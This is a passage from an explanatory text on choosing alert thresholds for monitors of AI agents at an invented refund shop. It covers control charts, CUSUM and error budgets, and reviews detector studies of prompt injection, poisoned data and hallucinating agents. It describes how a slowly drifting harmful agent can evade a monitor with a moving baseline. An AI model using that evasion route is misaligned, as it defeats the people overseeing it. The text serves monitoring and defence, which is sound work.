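The approval rule needs no baseline, but most measurements at the invented refund shop vary on a normal day. Somebody has to decide how unusual a value must be before a person gets a message or software stops a payment. That threshold depends on what the person would do with the alert and how much harm a false alarm or a missed problem would cause.

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

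Suppose a monitor gives each refund a probability p of being harmful. Checking a harmless refund wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, or about 4 euros. A harmful refund that nobody checks costs the shop 96 euros on average. If a check always prevents the loss, an alert wastes 4(1 − p) euros on average, while silence loses 96p. The shop should alert when the second amount is larger, which happens when

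p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 4 / (4 + 96) = 4%

For large refunds, where a miss might cost 396 euros, the same formula gives a threshold of 1%. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1957 and 1970 work and concludes that a threshold is an economic quantity, which operators must be able to change when the stakes change. The shop can therefore run one detector with two thresholds.

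Few monitors produce reliable probabilities, so operators set thresholds on quantities they can measure directly. Four methods are common, and each suits a different kind of measurement.

### Absolute limits for forbidden actions

The limit for large refunds without approval is zero, so the first case triggers the alert and no statistics are needed. Six Sigma Material, a training site on quality control, likewise advises against using a control chart where a single defect means the process is out of control.

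An absolute limit fails if the rule behind it is badly written. A rule that checks only single payments would miss the split refunds described earlier, so the rule has to add up all payments for an order. Late records cause false alarms. If the approval system writes its entry a few seconds after the payment company does, the monitor will wrongly report the approval as missing. Waiting a minute before alerting would remove these false alarms, but it would also delay the alert for a payment that really lacked approval. It is better for the payment tool to refuse any payment without an approval on file and for the alert to count the refusals.

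A count of zero can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), people who reviewed alerts about disease data couldn't tell a calm day from a badly calibrated system, which made them less willing to use it. To check for this, the shop can feed its monitor one fake unapproved refund each morning and repair the monitor if no alert arrives within five minutes.

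Absolute limits work poorly for quantities that vary for legitimate reasons. The task record for the food mixer set a limit of 15 model calls, but a legitimate dispute may need 16. If an alert were triggered at the sixteenth call, difficult customers would cause most of the alerts.

### Baselines for each type of task

For quantities that vary, the shop can compare a new task with normal tasks of the same type. The simplest way is to use a percentile. The shop collects the policy agent's turn times on disputes that a person has checked, and alerts when a new turn takes longer than 99% of them. In general, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the normal values, where α is the share of normal tasks that the shop is willing to flag. If α is 1% and the shop handles 400 disputes a day, it should expect four false alerts a day even if nothing is wrong.

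Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, set their threshold this way, using only successful runs and allowing the monitor to flag 10% of them. Their data also show that the type of task matters. Failed customer-service runs had longer transcripts than successful ones in 74% of comparisons on airline tasks and 46% on retail tasks, where guessing would give 50%. This is because agents that failed on airline tasks worked longer before giving up, while those that failed on retail tasks stopped slightly earlier. An alert for long transcripts would therefore be useful for airline tasks but worse than guessing for retail tasks.

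Percentile thresholds work for skewed quantities such as latency, where a few values are very large. But they flag only unusual values, and a failure can produce ordinary ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out another weakness, which comes from applying one threshold to a whole task. A monitor's score may normally change as the task progresses, so a value that is alarming at step 2 may be typical at step 20.

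For rates, such as the share of tasks with a failed tool call, the usual tool is a control chart. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, describes the version for proportions, called a p-chart. It places limits a chosen number of standard errors above and below the normal rate. With the usual three,

upper limit = p̄ + 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

where p̄ is the normal rate and n the number of tasks in the period. Suppose at least one tool call fails in 4% of the shop's tasks on a normal day. For a day with 2,000 tasks, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000), or 0.44 percentage points, and the upper limit is 5.3%. An average hour has only 83 tasks. Its standard error is 2.15 points, and the upper limit is about 10.5%.

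Applying the daily limit to each hour would cause nearly six false alerts a day. Five affected tasks out of 83 are enough to exceed 5.3%, and this happens by chance in about 24% of hours. With the hourly limit applied to the whole day, errors could double to 8% without an alert. The shop should recalculate the limit each time from the actual number of tasks. In a night hour with 20 tasks, for example, it rises to about 17%.

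The formula assumes that the rate varies roughly along a bell curve, which isn't true for small samples. Six Sigma Material's rule of thumb is to calculate exact limits from the binomial distribution when the sample size times the error rate is below 5. For the shop's hour, this is 83 × 0.04, or about 3.3, so the rule applies. The 10.5% limit triggers an alert at nine affected tasks. The exact calculation shows that this will happen by chance about once a week, compared with once a month under the bell curve. Raising the trigger to ten tasks reduces false alarms to about one every 23 days.

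A p-chart also assumes that every task has the same chance of failing. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* gives the example of a supplier that prioritises its big customers. Their orders are more likely to arrive on time, so a p-chart of all late orders isn't valid. The shop has the same problem with simple returns and disputes. Suppose tool calls fail in 2.5% of simple returns and 10% of disputes. In June, when 20% of requests are disputes, the overall rate is 4%. If disputes returned to March's 50%, the overall rate would rise to 6.25%, well above the daily limit, even though neither type was failing more often. The shop should therefore chart the two types separately. At June's volumes, the limits would be 3.7% for simple returns and 14.5% for disputes.

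Setting limits at three standard errors is a convention, and it can produce too many false alarms. If a process is stable and its values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them, or about one in 370, fall outside the limits by chance. A chart with one point a day would give about one false alarm a year. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that measured temperatures 30 times an hour, so the same rate meant a false alarm every 12 hours of production. In practice, the charts would have stopped the factory far more often than its own rules did. The shop should choose the multiple by working out how many alerts each option would produce in a normal month.

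### Small lasting shifts

A control chart checks each point separately, so it can miss a small change that persists. If the share of tasks with a failed tool call rises from 4% to 4.5% and stays there, the daily share will remain well below 5.3% on most days, even though ten more tasks are affected every day.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses. Each day's value is first expressed in standard deviations above normal, as y = (x − μ)/σ. Then

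C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + y − k)

and the chart triggers an alert when C exceeds h. The allowance k removes ordinary fluctuation from the sum, and the maximum stops good days from building up credit against later bad ones. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, sets k to half the shift that the operator wants to catch. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and the chapter pairs it with an h of 5.

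At the shop, the normal value is 80 affected tasks a day and the standard deviation is 8.8. One week might look like this.

| Day | Affected tasks out of 2,000 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 93 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 88 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 95 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 91 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 97 | 1.9 | 5.4 |

The alert comes on day 7. The control chart would have needed 107 affected tasks in one day, and no day came close.

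The textbook chapter compares the average number of points until an alert, for charts that watch for changes in both directions.

| Shift in standard deviations | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is far quicker for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones, so operators often run both. After a repair, they can also start the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

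The method can monitor a single task as well as a daily rate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to the steps of an agent's run. When an agent drifts slowly, each step is easy to predict from the one before, so a check that covers only the last few steps never reaches its threshold, but the sum of small deviations can.

CUSUM depends heavily on knowing the normal value. If the shop estimated its baseline from only five days, it could easily be off by 0.2 percentage points. That error is nearly half a standard deviation and would look like a lasting shift, so the chart would raise a false alarm every month or two. Changing volumes also cause difficulty because a quiet Sunday has a larger standard deviation than a busy Monday. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends limits that change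 over time to keep the chance of a false alarm constant. Setting these limits usually requires simulation.

### Service-level targets

An operator may care more about keeping a promise to customers this month than about whether today is unusual. Engineers call such a promise a service-level objective. Suppose the shop promises that 99% of tasks in any 30 days will finish without a technical failure. If it handles 60,000 tasks in that time, its error budget, the number of failures the promise allows, is 600.

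Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook for engineers who keep services running, bases alerts on how fast a service uses up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, it lasts three. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives the formula for the threshold:

burn rate = share of budget used × length of the whole period / length of the alert window

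Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its error budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. For the shop, these starting values work out as follows.

| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Failure rate | Failures at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 14.4% | 12 of 83 |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 6% | 30 of 500 |
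| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 1% | 60 of 6,000 |

If every task started failing, the shop would reach 12 failures in about nine minutes.

Google uses several windows because simpler rules fail. A service with a 99.9% target that alerts whenever its error rate over ten minutes exceeds 0.1% could send 144 alerts a day and still meet its target. If the rule also requires the high error rate to last an hour, a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never triggers it. A single one-hour rule at a burn rate of 36 misses a service with a burn rate of 35, which uses up the month's error budget in 20.5 hours. Google also adds a short window, one-twelfth as long as the main one, and alerts only when the error rate is over the limit in both. Without the short window, the alert would continue after the repair until the old errors left the main window.

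The shop handles only about seven tasks in five minutes, so one or two failures decide whether the short window's condition holds. Google gives the example of a system with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and would page an engineer immediately. Google's remedies include sending artificial requests and combining small services for monitoring. The shop could replay old refunds with payments switched off, but successful replays can hide a fault that affects only real customers.

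The method also fails with low targets. Suppose the shop promised 80% verified completion, a little below its current 83.6%. Even if every task failed, the burn rate would be 100/20 = 5, so neither of the alerts that wake an engineer could fire. The shop also learns about verified completion only after somebody checks a sample, often the next day, which is too late for a one-hour window. A control chart suits that metric better. An error budget is also wrong for missing approvals, because it would let the agents skip a certain number of required approvals before anyone reacted.

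### When harmful tasks are rare

A threshold can produce few false alarms as a share of normal tasks and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 of the shop's 2,000 daily tasks drift in a harmful way. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,990. The shop gets 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so the alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is near 8%. With r for the share of harmful tasks, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

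precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

For half of the alerts to be real, the shop can have only 9 false ones. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to 9/1,990, or about 0.45%, which is one-eleventh of its current rate.

Raising the threshold usually lowers detection too, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) notes in its analysis of rare targets. If the threshold that gives a 0.45% false-alarm rate also cut detection to 50%, the shop would get 5 true alerts and 9 false ones, for a precision of 36%.

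Security teams know this problem as the base-rate fallacy. In one large security centre described in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless runs. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks. Its precision would have been 11.7% if all the harmless runs had been ordinary and 3.9% if they had all been difficult. A shop that tunes its threshold on simple returns will therefore get lower precision when its agents handle disputes.

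A precision of 8% can be worthwhile. At the costs assumed above, the 9 true alerts save 864 euros a day and the 100 false ones waste about 400. But the alerts just above the threshold may still cost more than they save. If a slightly higher threshold removed 50 false alerts and one true one, the shop would save 200 euros in checking and lose 96, so it should raise the threshold.

Reviewers may run out of time even when checking more alerts would still save money. At ten minutes each, 109 alerts take 18 hours, more than two people can do in a working day. Naagarajan and Streif, whose detector also has low precision when failures are rare, recommend using it to rank runs for review. If the shop can check 30 refunds a day, it checks the 30 with the highest scores. It also needs a fixed alert threshold, because the list would still contain only 30 refunds on a day when 300 go wrong.

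### Many metrics and related tasks

Suppose the shop watches 40 metrics, each with a daily false-alarm rate of 0.27%. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 1 − 0.9973⁴⁰, or 10%. Checking them every hour would produce two or three false alarms a day. To keep the daily chance for all 40 below 5%, the shop can divide 5% by 40 and allow each metric 0.125% (the Bonferroni correction). That widens the limits from 3 to about 3.2 standard errors, so real problems take a little longer to detect.

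The correction has little downside for 40 metrics, but it doesn't rank the alerts. In the public-health system, thresholds on millions of data streams produced tens of thousands of alarms with no standard way to rank them. Reviewers missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in indicators lower down the screen. The shop can avoid much of this by sending alerts for only a few metrics, such as missing approvals and unanswered hand-offs, and leaving the rest on a dashboard for engineers who are already investigating. Google warns against setting separate parameters for each of 100 services, and sorts requests into five classes by how reliable they need to be.

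However, tasks and metrics are rarely independent. An outage at the model provider, for example, can affect all five agents and many refunds at once. The shop should group alerts that start at the same time so that it gets only one message per outage.

Related tasks also make the p-chart's limits too narrow. If tasks come in groups of m that share the same conditions, and failures within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.7, and the shop's daily limit should be 6.2% instead of 5.3%. The shop can instead base the limit on how much its daily rate varied over the last 60 normal days.

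Calls within one task are also related, which affects how many harmless tasks are stopped if a single alert can stop a task. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of calls and each refund takes ten calls. If the errors are independent, 9.6% of harmless refunds will stop. If the monitor flags all ten calls in a refund whenever it flags one, only 1% will stop. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that flags did cluster within runs, so it set one threshold for reviewing calls and a stricter one for halting an agent. The researchers had to set the stricter threshold on runs that they had not used to train the monitor.

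### Combining signals

Two weak signals can be more informative together. Naagarajan and Streif standardise each signal on successful runs and add the results:

D = Σ (signal − normal mean) / normal standard deviation

One approach gives every signal the same weight, because tuning the weights requires known failures and hardly improved the results. Adding the signals together works when a higher value of each one is always worse.

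Some problems appear only as an odd combination, such as a slow turn that produced very little text. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a preprint without peer review, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how signals normally move together. For two standardised signals x and y with correlation ρ, its square is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

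If the correlation between latency and text length is 0.8, a turn that is two standard deviations above normal on both has a D² of 4.4. A turn with latency two standard deviations above normal and text length one below has a D² of 22.8. If both signals follow bell curves, only 1% of normal turns exceed 9.2, so the second turn triggers an alert and the first doesn't. Simply adding the deviations would have ranked the first turn as more unusual. In the preprint's simulations, using this distance with adjustable limits cut false positives from 4.5% to 0.9% compared with fixed limits, but the simulated anomalies may be easier to separate from normal turns than real ones.

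Another way to combine signals is to run a second check only on tasks that the first flagged. If the second check also detects 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the shop's 109 alerts shrink to 8 true and 5 false. That gives a precision of 62%, but only if the two checks make independent mistakes. Two judge models that both rely on a confident closing message would make the same mistakes.

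### The first weeks after launch

A new system has no baseline, and a strict threshold needs a large one. Suppose the shop sets its threshold at the highest score among n normal tasks. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below α, it needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That means 59 tasks for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 665 for the 0.45% calculated above. These numbers assume the tasks are independent, and related tasks would require more. If a new type of request arrives 20 times a day, collecting enough tasks for a 1% limit would take 15 days.

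The first 50 tasks are too few to set a strict threshold, because it would have to come from the tail of a fitted curve, where there are no observations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses only thresholds that the observed scores can support, and makes no claim where they can't support one. For the shop, this would mean having a person check every refund of a new type until there are enough normal cases to set a threshold, though absolute limits work from the first day.

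Harmful cases are harder to collect than normal ones. *Removable Defects* points out that a well-run system stops producing catastrophes, so examples have to come from history, simulation or other people's failures. The shop can use a baseline of normal refunds to work out how often a threshold will cause false alarms, but not how many harmful refunds the threshold will miss. The shop has to estimate that by planting faults in the copy of its system.

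### Recalibration without absorbing drift

Baselines go out of date. A new model may call tools more often, and the shop's old limits would then trigger an alert every day. A moving baseline that uses the last 30 days can fix this, but it also adapts to a system that is slowly getting worse.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared a fixed baseline with one drawn from the last 200 steps, using a simulated group of five agents. The agents asked each other questions, some of which had changing answers, and stored what they learned. The monitor summarised the group's answers as one number per step and set limits a few standard deviations above and below its average. The fixed baseline led to repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while the number stayed mostly within the limits when the baseline was the last 200 steps.

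Then one agent turned harmful and began answering with a meaningless set phrase. The moving baseline clearly detected the change when the agent went from normal behaviour to 75% bad answers within 10 steps. When the change took 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the monitor largely missed it, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. Helm and colleagues also prove that for any monitor with a moving baseline, an agent that changes slowly enough can shift the group up to a certain point without detection. Their system was small and artificial, but the weakness comes from the arithmetic of a moving average, so it also applies to the shop.

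Suppose the shop's tool-error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. A baseline averaged over the last 30 days trails the current rate by only about 0.16 points, far less than the 1.3 points between the baseline and its limit. After a year, the rate has risen from 4% to nearly 8%, probably without an alert that anyone would link to the trend. The rate would have passed a fixed limit of 5.3% for good after about four months, and a CUSUM against the original 4% would have triggered an alert much sooner.

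The adjustable limit in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* discounts old scores even faster. It compares each new score with a running average that includes the new score, at a recommended weight of 0.2 to 0.3. With a weight of 0.25, a steadily rising score settles only three steps' worth of change above its average. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations per step therefore produces a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, however far the score has moved in total. The preprint reports good results on gradual drift in simulations, but this part of the monitor would miss a slow enough change.

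The shop can avoid choosing between the two by starting a new baseline only after a recorded event, not because time has passed. Before it replaces the policy agent's model, it replays 300 old requests through both versions with payments switched off. If tool errors rise from 4% to 5% because the new model makes more calls, the manager decides whether that is acceptable and logs the decision. The new baseline then starts with the new version, once a person has checked a sample of its refunds against their task records. A rewritten prompt needs the same checks, because it can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can.

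A series of approved changes can add up to a large decline, so the shop should keep its launch baseline permanently and limit the total decline from it. If the error rate is 4% at launch and each of four updates adds one percentage point, each update may look reasonable to the manager who approves it, but together they double the error rate. Limits on forbidden actions stay the same even when a baseline changes.

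### Universal cut-offs

Some vendors publish thresholds meant to suit every company. *How to measure agent performance*, a guide from DataRobot, which sells an agent platform, recommends goal accuracy of at least 85%, with immediate attention to anything below 80%. It also recommends that agents follow prescribed workflows at least 95% of the time and give false answers less than 2% of the time in customer-facing work. The guide cites no data or study for these numbers.

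The 85% cut-off gives contradictory results for the shop. On the invented day described earlier, the shop passes on reported completion (95%) but fails on verified completion (83.6%). It would also have failed in March (82.5%) and passed in June (87.4%) because the mix of tasks changed, even though its agents had become worse at both types of request. The daily check of 200 refunds, with its interval of 79% to 88%, is too imprecise to distinguish urgent trouble from a pass.

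The 95% target for following workflows is more dangerous. If three of 100 large refunds go out without approval, the agents have followed the rule 97% of the time and still meet the target.

The case for a universal cut-off would be stronger if records from many companies, measured with the same definitions, showed losses rising sharply below 85%. Even then, the right threshold would vary between companies, because a missed problem or a false alarm has different consequences in a shop than in a hospital. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, accordingly let each organisation decide when a risk needs action, based on its appetite for risk. DataRobot's guide advises companies to allow for normal variation and to base alert thresholds on business impact, which is sounder advice than its fixed numbers.

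Google's 2%, 5% and 10% are also rules of thumb, but they are shares of a budget set by the operator's own target, and Google presents them as starting points that depend on the service. A new shop with no data could likewise use 85% as a starting point for its simple returns, then replace it after a month of checked refunds.

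## How well do the alarms work?

Researchers test an alarm on agent runs whose outcome they already know. The detection rate is the share of faulty runs that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that do. Published results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and much of the difference comes from the test data.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

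LumiMAS, whose event log an earlier section described, learns from runs without faults. Solomon and colleagues trained a kind of neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on normal runs, it rebuilds similar runs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference:

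error = Σ(original − rebuilt)² / number of values

Suppose the policy agent at the invented refund shop takes a turn whose duration, token count and number of tool calls are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.0 standard deviations from normal. If the network rebuilds these values as 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0, the error is about 0.007. If the agent is stuck in a loop, the values might be 4, 5 and 6. The network might rebuild those as 1, 1 and 2 because the training runs contained nothing similar, and the error would be about 13.7.

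One of LumiMAS's autoencoders takes in 35 measurements of each agent's turn, such as duration, tokens and failed tool calls. Another takes in embeddings of what the models wrote. Both process a run in order, so they can learn how runs usually unfold as well as the usual size of each value. A third autoencoder combines the compressed lists of numbers that the other two produce.

Solomon and colleagues used seven applications, each with three to five agents, that did jobs such as planning trips and summarising home inspections. They trained the detector on more than 2,000 fault-free runs of each application, then tested it on 200 runs, half of them faulty. Some faults were attacks that put malicious instructions in a user's request or on a web page, or put false entries in a database. The others were made-up content (hallucinations) and biased answers, which two specially built applications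 provoked with difficult questions.

Across seven faults, with GPT-4o mini running the agents, the combined detector caught 77% of faulty runs on average and wrongly flagged 27% of harmless ones. It did best on malicious web pages, with 94% detection and 6% false alarms. It did slightly worse than chance on the false database entries, catching 61% of the faulty runs but flagging 65% of the harmless ones.

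The detector took 0.057 seconds on average to score a run, while the fastest method that used a language model took 8.4 seconds. These figures cover only computing time, and Solomon and colleagues don't report the delay between a fault and its alarm. In refund R-4711, the payment agent finished at 25.8 seconds and the task ended at 31, so a monitor that waited for the complete run would alert about five seconds after the payment. In the log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues, only four of nine anomaly-detection studies, including LumiMAS, could analyse a run in progress. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a design better suited to payments, in which a verifier checks the run at intervals and halts it before the next step if it finds a problem.

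### Sorting and explaining the alarms

When the detector flags a run, LumiMAS gives the log to a language model, which labels it as harmless or as one of five kinds of failure. A second model then looks for the agent that introduced the problem and explains how it spread.

The classifier is better at recognising harmless runs than at naming faults. In a test on 800 logs, it correctly labelled 95% of harmless runs and 78% of biased ones, but misclassified most of the hallucinations, web-page attacks and false database entries. It is still useful as a filter. In one set of tests, adding it to the combined detector cut the average false-alarm rate from 28% to 10%, while detection fell from 76% to 68% and the average time per run rose to about 10 seconds.

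Three experts rated the explanations 7.3 out of 10. They could see the correct answer, so their scores show that the explanations fit known failures. An engineer investigating an unknown failure might find the explanations less helpful, or be misled by one that is plausible but wrong.

### Silent failures and their labels

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues studied a stock-market assistant with three agents and a writing assistant with nine. They varied the questions, instructions and models instead of planting faults, and calculated 16 features for each run.

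The best detector tested was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and learns from labelled examples of normal and faulty runs. On the stock-market assistant, it caught 425 of 438 anomalies, and the published precision implies that it wrongly flagged 1 of 271 normal runs. On the writing assistant, it caught 85 of 86 anomalies but wrongly flagged 6 of 49 normal runs, or 12%. SVDD, which learns only from normal runs and draws a boundary around them, caught almost as many anomalies but had higher false-alarm rates, at 3% on the stock-market assistant and 24% on the writing assistant.

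These results depend heavily on how the researchers defined an anomaly. They labelled a run as anomalous if it departed from the path an expert expected, contained an error status, or called any agent or tool more than once. The most influential features included the number of tools and steps, so the detectors could score well largely by learning the labelling rule. A short program could find every repeated call without any training. At the shop, the same rule would flag the order-lookup agent for looking up two items, even if the customer had returned both.

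The labels also don't establish whether the final answer was right. Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the answer as a kind of silent failure, but they did not label it. The anomalies their detectors missed included short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything or causing an error. An operator is also most likely to miss these runs.

### Scenarios written by a language model

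MI9, which combines rules about sequences of actions with the comparison of past and present behaviour described earlier, has the highest detection rate among these studies. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them harmless. The others covered threats such as prompt injection, poisoned data and unauthorised access, mostly in drug companies, banks, chip manufacturers and law firms. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations. OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, two tracing tools that were each paired with a general program for enforcing rules, detected 94.0% and 68.5% respectively.

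A language model wrote the scenarios and a larger one wrote the logs, so the data did not come from working agents. The first model, with different instructions, then scored the results. MI9's logs also included events such as changes of goal and memory lookups, which the other two systems did not record. The test therefore supports the modest claim that monitors do better when the log contains evidence of the violation.

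Wang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.0121% for MI9, but they calculated it by dividing false alarms by all alarms. They don't give the share of the 362 harmless scenarios that triggered an alarm. MI9 also did not stop every violation it detected. It gave an early signal for 67% of violations and stopped 58% of attempts.

### Graphs and judge models

A graph-based detector represents a run as a network and looks for unusual structure. *MAADBench* (2026), a test suite for such detectors, represents each agent as a point and draws an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second acts after the first. Each point stores that agent's instructions, and each arrow stores the text passed between the two agents.

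Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt two detectors of this general type and tested them on 660 simulated customer-service runs by a single agent. They measured how often each detector rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. The detector that looked for repeated cycles scored 67%, and the one that looked for rare graph structures scored 62%. Simply counting the steps scored 72%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Most of the failed runs had stopped early and handed the customer to a person, so they contained little unusual structure.

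In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), a graph-based detector was better at finding errors in individual actions than text classifiers, beating them by more than 5% on average across four test sets. Judge models performed poorly throughout. *GRADE* (2026) found that neural networks built for graphs did worse on agent runs than a few simple graph features, though it could not establish why. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a graph method's first guess at the cause of a known failure was right in 94.9% of 550 cases. This figure doesn't measure how well the method would work as an alarm.

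Judge models can fail by flagging nearly everything. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-24B to judge whether each run had failed, and it flagged 99% of them. Ranking the runs by its confidence gave 43%, no better than guessing. Success depended on the final state of the database, and successful runs could end with the same polite hand-off as failed ones. GPT-4o did better as a judge in Solomon and colleagues' tests, where it was given each agent's input and output. Its results ranged from 21% detection with 6% false alarms on hallucinations to 97% detection with 87% false alarms on malicious web pages. Mohammadi's judge, described earlier, did far better when it checked each step of a scripted task, so these failures may partly reflect how broad the question was.

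### The results side by side

The LumiMAS and GPT-4o figures are averages over the seven faults. Where two figures are given, the first is for the stock-market assistant and the second is for the writing assistant.

| Detector | Data source | Fault type | Unit scored | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS, combined | Test runs of five applications | Attacks, hallucinations, bias | Run | 77% | 27% |
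| LumiMAS with classifier | Test runs of the same applications | Attacks, hallucinations, bias | Run | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o judge | Test runs of the same applications | Attacks, hallucinations, bias | Run | 81% | 40% |
| XGBoost | Test runs of two assistants | Repeated calls, errors, unexpected paths | Run | 97%, 99% | 0.4%, 12% |
| SVDD | Test runs of two assistants | Repeated calls, errors, unexpected paths | Run | 96%, 98% | 3%, 24% |
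| MI9 | Logs written by a language model | Attacks and rule violations | Violation | 99.8% | Not reported |
| OpenTelemetry with rules | Logs written by a language model | Attacks and rule violations | Violation | 94.0% | Not reported |
| LangSmith with rules | Logs written by a language model | Attacks and rule violations | Violation | 68.5% | Not reported |
| Model's internal activity | Simulated customer service | Unplanted failures | Run | About 63% | 10%, set in advance |
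| Graph rarity | Simulated customer service | Unplanted failures | Run | Ranking only | Ranking only |
| Mistral-24B judge | Simulated customer service | Unplanted failures | Run | Flagged 99% of all runs | Flagged 99% of all runs |

Most of these rows can't be ranked against each other. For example, XGBoost was tested on finding repeated tool calls and LumiMAS on finding biased answers, so XGBoost's much better result doesn't show that it is the better alarm.

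### When half of the test runs are faulty

In LumiMAS's tests, about 75% of alarms were real because half the runs were faulty. If 10 of the shop's 2,000 daily tasks drift harmfully, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 8 true alarms and 531 false ones. Only 1.4% of alarms would be real, by the precision formula given earlier.

Accuracy, the share of all runs that a detector classifies correctly, is even less useful. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate on LumiMAS's test set and 99.5% accurate at the shop. LumiMAS would be about 75% and 73% accurate, so at the shop it would look worse than no monitor.

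The balanced data also affected the threshold. Solomon and colleagues chose the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection, on a second set of runs that was also half faulty. With so many faults, a false alarm lowers the score relatively little. The shop would need a stricter threshold, which would reduce both false alarms and detection, so the 1.4% depends partly on the threshold chosen.

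Naagarajan and Streif's data were skewed even further, since 596 of their 660 runs failed. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, about 98% of their main detector's alerts on that data would be correct. They calculate that this share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did.

Small test sets can't establish a low false-alarm rate either. Even with no false alarms on LumiMAS's 100 harmless test runs, the true rate could plausibly have been 3%, by the calculation used earlier for new baselines. At the shop, that would mean about 60 false alarms a day.

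### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault can leave clearer signs than a natural one. One of the attacks on LumiMAS's applications made a model answer in a format that the program couldn't read. This made the run longer and used more tokens, which the detector measures directly, and the detector caught every case. It caught only about 65% of the hallucinations and biased answers, which the models produced on their own. These are different kinds of fault, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to planting.

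Many natural failures have no single wrong action that a researcher could copy. Naagarajan and Streif replayed their 596 failures to find the step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal, and found such a step in only 66 (11%). In most failures, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable. But the share of failures with such a step depends on the agent and the task, and it was 87% for GPT-4.1 in simulated telecom tasks. A test that plants only harmful actions may therefore suit one system but miss most of another's failures.

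Synthetic normal runs can be misleading too. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

People have to label natural failures, and they sometimes disagree. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, and a third person settled their disagreements. This level of agreement is good enough for testing an alarm, but a near-perfect detector score on such labels should raise suspicion.

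The shop already gets natural failures from its reviewer, who checks 200 reported completions a day and finds about 24 wrong. Ten days therefore provide about 240 wrong results and 1,760 correct ones. If a detector flags 120 of the wrong results, its detection rate is 50%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The share of correct results it flags is its false-alarm rate on real refunds. The shop would still need planted faults to test whether the detector catches problems that rarely appear in the sample, such as a missing approval.

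### A new tool, model or platform

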